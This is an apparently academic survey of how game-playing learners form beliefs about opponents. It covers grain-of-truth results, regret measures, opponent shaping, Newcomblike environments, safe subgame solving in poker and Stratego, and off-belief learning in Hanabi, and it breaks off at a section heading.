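A Bayesian player can avoid the stationarity assumption by treating the whole series of rounds as one game. She starts with a prior over the strategies her opponent might use for the series and updates it as she sees his moves. A strategy for the whole series can be a learning rule, so she can hold it fixed while expecting his behaviour to change.

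In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem requires that each player choose a best response to her beliefs, and that her prior give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this second condition a grain of truth.

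*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks the other will either cooperate for ever or start defecting permanently in some round, and will switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. If Player 1 is nearly sure that Player 2 will start defecting in round 6, her best response is to start in round 5, and Player 2 considers this strategy possible. Once anyone has defected, both players expect defection and defect themselves. So their best responses are among the strategies to which they give positive probability, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some round on.

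The condition is much harder to satisfy when the players consider a wider range of strategies. Suppose Rowena has learnt to predict Colin and always makes the matching choice. If his prior includes her strategy, he can learn to predict her too, and he will then make the opposite choice, so her predictions will be wrong. They could both avoid this by tossing coins, but a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomize.

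John Nachbar turned this difficulty into an impossibility theorem in 1997. According to Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no set of strategies for a game like Rowena and Colin's can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
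- Each player has a nearly best response in the set.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant in each round.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A program can query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to choose heads than tails, and then choose whichever one the oracle reports as less likely. An ordinary predictor would always be wrong about this program. The oracle avoids this error by answering at random, so that the program chooses heads with probability exactly one half.

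The set of strategies that can consult this oracle includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole set, so it contains a grain of truth. The set fails the third condition of Nachbar's theorem because some of its strategies randomize in ways that no deterministic strategy in the set can follow, so it is consistent with the theorem.

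No computer can run such an oracle exactly. A program can produce closer and closer approximations to its answers, but there is no way to compute how close they are. The players must also all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. So the construction shows that consistent beliefs of this kind can exist, but not that separate learners would develop them.

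A grain of truth may also not be enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a Bayesian player may then fail to learn to act optimally. Like the player who stayed out of the market, she may think it too risky to try the action that would correct her belief. Thompson sampling makes her try it, because from time to time she picks one of her hypotheses at random, according to the probability she gives it, and acts for a while as if it were true. If she thinks her opponent would share the market with probability 0.3, she enters in about three out of ten such periods and soon learns whether the opponent shares. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use Thompson sampling and a shared oracle come to play approximate best responses even in unknown games.

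### External regret and policy regret

Some learning rules require no prior. Instead, they guarantee that the player will have little regret, which measures how much better she could have done in the rounds already played. The usual measure is external regret. If she played a₁, a₂, … and her opponent played b₁, b₂, …, her external regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where u is her payoff and the sums run from round 1 to round T. She compares her total with what a single action a would have earned if he had made exactly the same moves. A rule has "no regret" if her regret per round shrinks towards zero or below as she plays on.

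This comparison goes wrong against tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Player 1 cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for T rounds and gets 2T. Her opponent cooperated every time, so if she holds his moves fixed, constant defection would have earned her 3T, and her external regret is T. But if she had defected throughout, he would have cooperated only in the first round, and she would have got 3 + (T − 1) = T + 2. Over 100 rounds, she got 200, and constant defection would have earned her 102, not the 300 calculated by holding his moves fixed.

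In this game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so her external regret is the number of rounds in which she cooperated. A player with no external regret must therefore defect in almost every round. Against tit-for-tat, she then averages about 1 per round instead of the 2 she would get by always cooperating.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a replacement. It is

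maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where bₜ(a) is the move he would have made in round t if she had played a from the start. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection now comes out T − 2 worse than what she did, and her policy regret is zero.

Policy regret is harder to keep low because the player doesn't see what her opponent would have done if she had acted differently. Suppose he will cooperate forever after one of her two possible first moves and defect forever after the other, and she doesn't know which move leads to cooperation. If she chooses wrongly, nothing she learns later can make up for it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learning rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent when the player sees only the payoffs of the actions she takes.

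They can guarantee it if the opponent remembers only a limited number of her moves. She repeats each action for a batch of rounds longer than his memory and compares batch totals. Suppose she uses batches of ten rounds against tit-for-tat. After a cooperative batch, cooperating again earns 20 and defecting earns 12. After a batch of defections, cooperating earns 18 and defecting again earns 10. Cooperating earns more in both cases because each batch is long enough for his reaction to affect her payoffs.

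*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In its example, a player whose last two moves were the same gets ½ for repeating that move and 1 for changing it. If her last two moves differed, she gets 0 whatever she does. Always making the same move earns ½ per round, which is the best she can do in the long run, because a 0 follows every 1. But with her past moves held fixed, a different move would have earned her 1 in each round, so her external regret grows by ½ per round. She can keep her external regret low only by earning almost nothing, which makes her policy regret high.

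The environment in this example does not maximize a payoff of its own. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears if both players use no-external-regret rules that are stable, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves would hardly affect what the rule does next. Many standard rules are stable. Holding such an opponent's moves fixed is nearly harmless, since he would have reacted very little to a recent deviation. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because changing a single move completely changes its response.

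Policy regret allows the opponent's behaviour to change but still assumes that his way of reacting to the learner is fixed. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by giving him a fixed rule that maps the learner's last few policies to his own policy. If she uses one policy for long enough, his response settles.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier versions restrict the players too much. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues compare a player's results only with those of constant actions, not with those of responsive strategies such as tit-for-tat. Limiting memory also doesn't limit how long a deviation affects play. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects once, they take turns defecting forever, even though each remembers only the last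 round.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare a player with alternatives that can respond to the past and change over time, while the opponents respond too. Two tit-for-tat players have no regret by this measure. The measure has to limit how strongly strategies can depend on the past, because otherwise regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In experiments with games such as Stag Hunt, where players do best by cooperating but risk doing badly if the other doesn't, minimizing the new kinds of regret led to more cooperation.

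### Which alternatives should a player compare?

Regret also depends on which deviations a player considers. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, call a player "hindsight rational" if, on average, she could not have gained from any deviation of a given kind. In each past game, they hold the others' strategies as they were and ask what would have happened if she had changed hers in one of these ways:

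| Deviation | What the player would have done |
|---|---|
| External | Used one fixed strategy in every game |
| Internal | Replaced one particular strategy with another whenever she used it |
| Swap | Replaced each of her strategies according to any rule |
| Causal | Played as she did up to some point in the game, then followed a fixed strategy for the rest |
| Action | Changed her move at one point, then gone back to her original instructions |
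| Counterfactual | Made whatever moves lead to a certain point, then gone back to her original instructions |

Suppose each of the three outcomes without a collision occurred a third of the time in a long record of games of Chicken. Player 1 would have earned less by always yielding or always holding, so she has no external regret. To check for internal regret, she looks separately at the games in which she yielded and those in which she held, and asks whether the other action would have earned her more. These are the same comparisons as in Aumann's correlated equilibrium, with the record of play replacing the chance device, so she has no internal regret either.

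The other kinds of deviation matter in games with several moves. In one of Morrill and colleagues' examples, a couple go to the ballet together half the time and to the football the other half. Player 1 gets 2 at the ballet and 1 at the football, so she averages 1.5. Before each outing, she could have upgraded both seats for free, which would have added 1 to each of their payoffs. With an action deviation, she changes only the seats and still goes where Player 2 goes, so she averages 2.5. With a causal deviation, she has to follow a fixed strategy after changing the seats. If she always goes to the ballet, she gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she still averages 1.5.

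Action deviations miss possible gains in other games. If a player must choose "in" twice to win a prize and chose "out" both times, changing one choice gains her nothing, but an external deviation can change both. Morrill and colleagues show that no kind of deviation that is practical to compute covers everything the others cover.

All these comparisons hold the opponent's strategy fixed within each game, including any responses to Player 1's moves. But they leave out any effect of those moves on the strategy the opponent chooses for the next game. A player's regret after cooperating with tit-for-tat therefore depends on whether we count each round as a game or the whole series as one game.

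### Learners that model the opponent's learning

Instead of holding the opponent's current strategy fixed, a learner can try to predict how he will change it. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine the two players' policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises her payoff u₁(θ₁, θ₂), with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner tries to raise

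u₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)),

where Δθ₂ is the next step she expects the opponent's learning to take. This step depends on θ₁, because he learns from the payoffs that her policy gives him. Researchers call methods of this kind opponent shaping.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the extra term matters. Suppose Player 1 cooperates with probability c after Player 2 cooperates and always defects after Player 2 defects. Player 2 gradually learns whether constant cooperation or constant defection is better for him. Constant cooperation earns him 2c per round on average and constant defection earns him 1, so he learns to cooperate if c is above 1/2.

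While her opponent cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 − c per round. If she holds his behaviour fixed, she keeps lowering c to get more, until it falls below 1/2 and he learns to defect. If she takes his learning into account, she exploits him by stopping just above 1/2. They keep cooperating most of the time, but she gets almost 2.5 per round and he gets barely more than 1.

This works only if he learns in the simple way she expects. Meulemans and colleagues point out that many methods of this kind implicitly assume that the other players don't themselves model anyone's learning. If two such learners meet, each is wrong about the other. Giving each a more sophisticated model of the other only recreates the problem at a higher level.

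In the usual approach, an agent has beliefs about an environment that doesn't include her own policy. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose "embedded" agents, which have beliefs about a whole universe that contains them and so predict their own actions too. What such an agent learns about her own behaviour can then be evidence about how others behave, for instance because several AI systems come from the same base model.

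Suppose Player 1 has played a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players cooperated in 45 rounds, both defected in 45, and each cooperated alone in five. If she counts only Player 2's moves, as in fictitious play, she believes he cooperates half the time, so she expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. If she records both players' moves together, she finds that he cooperated in 90 per cent of the rounds where she did and 10 per cent of the rounds where she didn't, so she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

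Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in the second way, evaluating actions as evidence, so two copies of the same agent can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues draw on Spohn's dependency equilibria and on Kalai and Lehrer's work to define new kinds of equilibrium that allow for such beliefs. They prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its actions are connected with the others'.

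So these agents give up both the independence condition and stationarity. Meulemans and colleagues argue that expecting similarity is natural, because their ideal agents favour simple hypotheses and a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. As in the case of the twins, a causal reasoner can expect similarity and still defect. The ideal agents also rely on reflective oracles to secure their grain of truth, so practical systems could only approximate them.

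### When the environment predicts the learner

Most reinforcement learners don't model other agents. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what such learners do when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But if such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off.

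The name "Newcomblike" comes from a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box if he expects her to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the small prize is worth 5 and the large one 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee the outcome of her randomizing. If her policy is to take only the closed box with probability p, he fills it with probability p. Then:

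- Taking only the closed box is worth 10p.
- Taking both boxes is worth 5 + 10p.
- The policy as a whole is worth p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take only the closed box every time, which earns 10. But under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed box. A learner who estimates the value of each action will see this difference and take both boxes more often. As she does, the closed box is empty more often, but the difference remains. If she settles on a policy, it is to take both boxes every time, which earns 5.

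Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of actions, whose estimates become accurate, and that eventually almost always take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, a condition Jeffrey placed on decisions. A policy is ratifiable if no action does better than those the learner takes, given that it has that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent that always has the same policy, the learner can therefore settle only on a strategy that is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. Two copies that learn the Prisoner's Dilemma together in this way can settle only on defection, although each would get more if both cooperated.

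The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose he predicts each individual action correctly nine times out of ten. Taking only the closed box then earns 9 on average, and taking both earns 5 + 1 = 6. The learner's estimates now reflect the connection between her action and the prediction, so she learns to leave the open box. She in effect holds the prediction fixed only when her rewards come from actions that she tried under the same policy and that the predictor couldn't tell apart, and she doesn't decide whether to do so.

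Some learners never settle on a policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will go to, and the agent survives only by going to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner who takes the action that looks best and explores less and less can't settle on this policy, because she never chooses the two cities equally often. A learner who randomizes more when her estimates are close can often settle on it if she reduces the randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even this second learner almost certainly never settles.

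An environment can also depend on what a policy would do in situations that never arise. In one example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent after each action to check whether the agent would have done the same if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets 1 if so and loses 1 if not. An agent that learns from its rewards to ignore them may still lose 1, because it might not have learned this if the rewards had all been zero, and so might have acted differently.

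More recent work has tried infra-Bayesian agents, which judge a policy by its worst expected result across a set of probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) considers such agents for problems like Newcomb's, arguing that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures their structure.

Bell and colleagues point to learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare the values of 5 + 5p for different p and settle on p = 1. The learner has to stick to one policy long enough to see how others respond to it, as in the batches that Arora, Dekel and Tewari use to keep policy regret low. For the self-driving car, that could mean driving carefully for months before other drivers notice and start to cut it off.

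## Is it safe for a game-playing program to compute beliefs from an assumed strategy?

A program that plays poker against a stranger can't keep to one policy for months to see how she responds. It has to work out from a few moves which cards she probably holds. A raise is evidence of a strong hand only if she raises more often with strong hands than with weak ones, so the program needs to assume a policy for her. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about her hand:

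P(hand | move) = P(hand) × P(move | hand) / P(move).

P(hand) is the probability, before her move, that she has that hand, and P(move | hand) comes from the assumed policy. P(move) is the sum of P(hand) × P(move | hand) over all the hands she could have.

### The coin game

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small zero-sum game to show how such a belief can mislead. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. She can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns her 0.5 if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If she plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and she loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong.

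Suppose Player 2 is a program that assumes she plays on with probability 3/4 when she sees heads and 1/2 when she sees tails. If she plays on, the program calculates

P(heads | plays on) = (½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × ½) = 0.6.

Guessing heads then has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and guessing tails has −0.2, so the program always guesses heads. If Player 1 foresees this, she gets 0.5 by selling when she sees heads and 1 by playing on when she sees tails, for an average of 0.75.

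The program satisfies the independence condition because it uses the same probability of heads, 0.6, to evaluate both guesses. But Player 1 can take the program's guess into account when she chooses her policy. Once she does, she plays on only when the coin is tails, but the program still assigns heads a probability of 0.6.

To find a safe guess, suppose the program guesses heads with probability g. Playing on is worth 1 − 2g to Player 1 with heads and 2g − 1 with tails. If g is above 1/4, she does best by selling heads and playing on with tails, and she averages (0.5 + 2g − 1)/2 = g − 1/4. If g is below 1/4, she does best by playing on with heads and selling tails, and she averages (1 − 2g − 0.5)/2 = 1/4 − g. So the program should guess heads with probability 1/4, which holds her average to 0. It can't do better, because she can always average 0 by selling.

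The program guesses only when the opponent hasn't sold, but the safe guess still depends on what selling is worth. If selling were worth −0.5 with heads and 0.5 with tails, the program should guess heads three-quarters of the time.

A more accurate assumption about Player 1 would not solve the problem. In an equilibrium where she sometimes plays on, she does so equally often with heads and tails, so the program's belief would be 1/2. Every guess would then look equally good, including always guessing heads. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) give a similar example in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* and note that a program can be highly exploitable even if the strategy it assumes is part of a Nash equilibrium.

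### Letting the opponent's earlier choice vary

Poker programs often start with a blueprint, a rough strategy for both players in the whole game. During play, they calculate a better strategy for the part of the game they have reached. In unsafe solving, the program assumes both players have followed the blueprint so far, as the guesser did. A safe method guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent can win by playing a best response to it than she would win in equilibrium.

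In the coin game, suppose the program's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit, in which case Player 1 wins 1. Playing on then gives her an average of 0 when the coin lands heads and 0.5 when it lands tails. If she sells on heads and plays on with tails, she averages 0.5 overall. Unsafe solving raises that overall average to 0.75.

A safe method called resolving starts with heads and tails equally likely, rather than assuming that Player 1 followed the blueprint. It gives her an imaginary choice between entering the guessing stage and opting out. If she opts out, she gets what she would have earned by playing on against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. If the program always guessed heads, she would opt out with heads and enter with tails, averaging 0.5. The program can hold her average to 0.25 by guessing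 heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time, so it rejects "always heads".

Resolving can still leave the blueprint unchanged, including its forfeits. A variant called maxmargin looks for the strategy that makes entering as unattractive as possible compared with opting out. Brown and Sandholm improve on both methods by considering what Player 1 gave up to reach this point. If she plays on with heads, she gives up the 0.5 she could have had by selling, so the program can safely let her win more with heads while it concentrates on tails. They call the amount she gives up a gift.

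| How the program chooses | Probability of guessing heads | Most that Player 1 can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin, counting the gift | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Resolving, with opt-out payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 |

A program that solves parts of a game separately must not count the same gift in more than one part. Suppose that after Player 1 plays on, a public coin toss sends the players to one of two identical guessing stages. When Player 1 holds heads, the program could let her win 1 in one stage if she won nothing in the other, since playing on would then be worth 0.5, the same as selling. If it solved each stage separately and let her win 1 in both, playing on would be worth 1, which is more than selling.

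The last row of the table uses the payoffs that Player 1 would get from playing on in equilibrium. A program doesn't know these payoffs in a large game, but it can often estimate them more accurately than the equilibrium strategies. In one simplified form of poker, Player 2 should win 37 units on average. Brown and Sandholm used a version of the game 0.02 per cent of its size to calculate a strategy for Player 1 and estimate Player 2's winnings. The strategy could lose 112 units, but the estimate was 35. A program that relies on such estimates gives up the strict guarantee, and its exploitability depends on how accurate they are.

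Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in another version of poker, using blueprints that sorted hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
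| Best method using estimates and gifts | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

With the two coarser blueprints, unsafe solving did much better than resolving, but with the finest one it produced a strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint itself. The program can't easily predict which will happen, because that depends on how an opponent could depart from the assumed strategy.

The usual safety guarantee covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still defines safety for these games, while *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) studies games with more players.

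### Public belief states

A program can learn the value of each chess position, but in the coin game the position after Player 1 plays on has no single value, because its value depends on the probability the guesser gives to heads. If that probability is 0.6, his best guess earns him 0.2 on average, and if it is 0.5, he earns 0 on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about poker, where a network given only the public history of a hand is evaluating a position "whose value is not well defined".

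The remedy is to make beliefs part of the position. A public belief state combines what everyone has seen with the probabilities of each player's possible private information. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the idea with a game where each player has one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for her real card. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both players' cards by Bayes' rule. Neither player has private information in this version, so a program can search it much as it would search a chess position.

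The two versions are equivalent only if each player's policy is common knowledge. This is true when Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, trains by playing against itself. But a stranger doesn't announce her policy, so the program has to assume one when it plays against her.

A version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double shows what can go wrong. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Suppose a program estimates that its opponent chooses rock with probability 0.4001, paper with 0.3999 and scissors with 0.2. Always playing paper is a best response to this estimate, though it gains only 0.0001 points on average. An opponent who foresees this can play scissors and win 2 points every time.

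ReBeL solves each part of the game by repeatedly revising both players' policies to reduce regret, discussed in the last section. In play, it stops at a random round and assumes that everyone follows the policies from that round. That assumption may be wrong in any given game, and the resulting choice may be easy to exploit. But the opponent doesn't know where the program stopped, so the program can safely play nothing but rock in a particular game, for example, as long as it does so in only 40 per cent of games.

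Brown and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates a Nash equilibrium on average in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee requires accurate estimates of the values of public belief states, but not a correct assumption about the opponent. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 0.069, over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

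Public belief states become impractical in games with too much hidden information, because the program has to track a probability for everything a player might privately know. A player in Texas hold'em can have any of 1,326 hands. In Stratego, a board game where players can't see which of their opponent's pieces is which, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different method for its Stratego program, Ataraxos.

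Ataraxos has a separate network that estimates the probabilities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained it on games that the program played against itself, so it assumes that an opponent plays as Ataraxos would. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements and plays out its options, using its own policy for both sides. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Sokota and colleagues tested this search by changing one part at a time:

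| Version | Elo rating (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search as used in matches | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has moved at random | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the original policy | 1733 |

Assuming the wrong policy for past moves lowered the rating by 70 points, but search still helped. When the search wasn't kept close to the original policy, the program did far worse than with no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search overfitting to quirks of the program's own policy that opponents don't share. The program uses that policy to predict future moves as well as to interpret past ones, so its beliefs about hidden pieces aren't the only cause of the drop.

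Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The result is good evidence that the program is hard for people to exploit, but it doesn't guarantee it. Kubicek and colleagues note that keeping a change to the policy small limits how much more exploitable the policy can become, but doesn't rule out an increase.

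Kubicek and colleagues compared this method with safe and unsafe solving. In small games, resolving improved weak blueprints the most. But it made the strongest blueprints slightly more exploitable in two of the three games, probably because the program had too little time and its estimates were noisy. The guarantee applies only once the program has found an equilibrium of the imaginary game. In larger games, unsafe solving often won by more than resolving did. The opponents in those larger games were following their own blueprints, so the results don't show how unsafe solving would do against an opponent trying to exploit it.

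### Off-belief learning

In a cooperative game, no player gains by exploiting the program, but it can still misread its partner. In the card game Hanabi, players can see their partners' cards but not their own. They give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Programs that train together develop conventions. For example, a hint that a card is green may come to mean "play this card". A partner from a different training run may not share the convention.

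Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret all past moves as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, while expecting everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. If π₀ picks moves at random, a hint that a card is green tells the agent only that the card is green, because a random player would be just as likely to give the hint if the card were useless. The agent therefore assumes that a partner who has played randomly so far will play competently from now on. This is usually false, but it prevents the agent from relying on conventions its partner may not know.

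In Hu and colleagues' test game, Ann sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline to guess. They get 10 points if he is right, lose 10 if he is wrong, and get 0.5 if he declines. Ann can signal with a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents that train together learn to use the light, but when Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs disagreed about what the light meant and lost 10 points. An off-belief Bob interprets Ann's actions as if she had chosen them at random. A random Ann would switch the light on as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns nothing from it and would decline to guess. Ann therefore gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and they get 10 − 5 = 5 points in every pairing.

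An agent that also expects its partner to act randomly in the future does worse. If Ann is such an agent, she expects Bob to guess at random, so she has no reason to show him the pet and ends the game for a payoff of 1.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the training, using each level's policy as the π₀ for the next. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been making sensible moves based on literal hints, and so can infer more from them. They compared these agents in two-player Hanabi with agents trained by an earlier method, Other-Play, which prevents some arbitrary conventions but not all:

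| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents from other runs of the same method | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

"Off-Belief Learning" proves that, if the amount of randomness in the agent's play is fixed, a given assumed strategy π₀ leads to a single learned strategy π₁. Agents that train separately should therefore play together as well as copies of one agent. The guarantee applies to games in which players take turns, and it doesn't cover partners that learned in another way. Even the best off-belief agents scored about 7 points less with the program that imitates human players than with each other.

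Later work has studied such partners more closely. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with stand-ins for human players built from more than 100,000 human games. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether pairing agents from different runs of the same program is a sufficient test, since two teams might implement the same method differently.

Researchers also use off-belief learning to study conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calculates a literal reading of hints exactly and treats the level 1 belief as a trained counterpart of that reading. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the successive levels to locate conventions in how people and AI agents play.

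Interpreting a partner's moves by one's own policy is still very effective in a team of copies, because the assumed policy is very nearly the partner's real one. Sokota and colleagues also applied the methods behind Ataraxos to Hanabi, where two copies of the resulting program averaged 24.65 points and got a perfect score in 78 per cent of games.

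## Can a trained network or language model be said to hold such a belief?

The Stratego program in the last section has a separate network for guessing hidden pieces, so we know where to look for its beliefs about them. Most learned agents have no such part. Training produces a policy by adjusting the numbers inside a network until the agent's actions earn more reward. In epistemic game theory, a player works out a strategy from a conjecture, but training can produce a strategy without one.

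Some designers avoid this problem by writing the conjecture into the agent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) do this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. Their agents assign probabilities to different types of opponent and calculate the value of each action from the policy they assume the opponent follows. In one of the paper's formulas, the agent's prediction of the opponent's move can depend on the agent's own move. If the players move simultaneously, the independence condition requires the prediction to be the same for every move the agent considers, which we could check by reading the predicted probabilities. The agents also monitor whether the opponent behaves as their model predicts. If it doesn't, they stop relying on the model and switch to a defensive policy, which may mean quitting the game.

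We can look for a conjecture in an agent's value estimates or its behaviour. If the agent is a language model, we can also look in its answers to questions.

### What an action-value assumes about the opponent

Many reinforcement learners keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward they would collect by taking action a in situation s and then following their usual policy. This includes actions the policy wouldn't choose, so the estimates can be used to compare alternatives. In Morrill and colleagues' terms, these alternatives are action deviations.

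The opponent doesn't appear in Q(s, a), but its policy affects the rewards. The estimates therefore reflect the opponents the agent met in training, weighted by how often the agent met them and, if it learns quickly, by how recently.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, we can work back from an agent's value estimates to a conjecture about its opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2p. An agent that values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2 acts as if p were 1/2. If it instead values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2, the first estimate implies that p is 0.9 and the second that it is 0.1, so no single conjecture fits both. Under the independence condition, defecting must be worth 1 more than cooperating.

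A gap other than 1 doesn't prove that the agent expects its move to affect the opponent's. The agent may have tried the two moves at different times, when the opponent was playing differently, or it may have tried one of them too rarely. In a repeated game, the gap can also differ because the opponent's strategy includes a response to defection in later rounds.

Suppose an agent cooperates in 996 of 1,000 rounds and defects in four, against an opponent who chooses by coin toss each time. Its estimate of the value of cooperating will be close to the true value of 1. Its estimate for defecting is the average of only four payoffs, each 3 or 1. There is a 1/16 chance that the opponent defects in all four of those rounds, in which case the agent values defecting at 1 when it is really worth 2. That low estimate would be due to bad luck, but it could be mistaken for a belief that the opponent punishes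 defection.

If the agent has never tried an action, its estimate of that action's value depends on where the learning started or on how the network generalizes from other situations. The agent tends to correct overestimates, because it tries the action and sees the result, but underestimates can last because it avoids the action. An agent that learns only from a fixed record of past games can't correct either kind of error. So an agent may value entering a market at 0 without any information about whether its opponent would start a price war. Its behaviour would look the same as that of the player in a self-confirming equilibrium who stayed out because she was certain of a price war.

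### One policy can fit many beliefs

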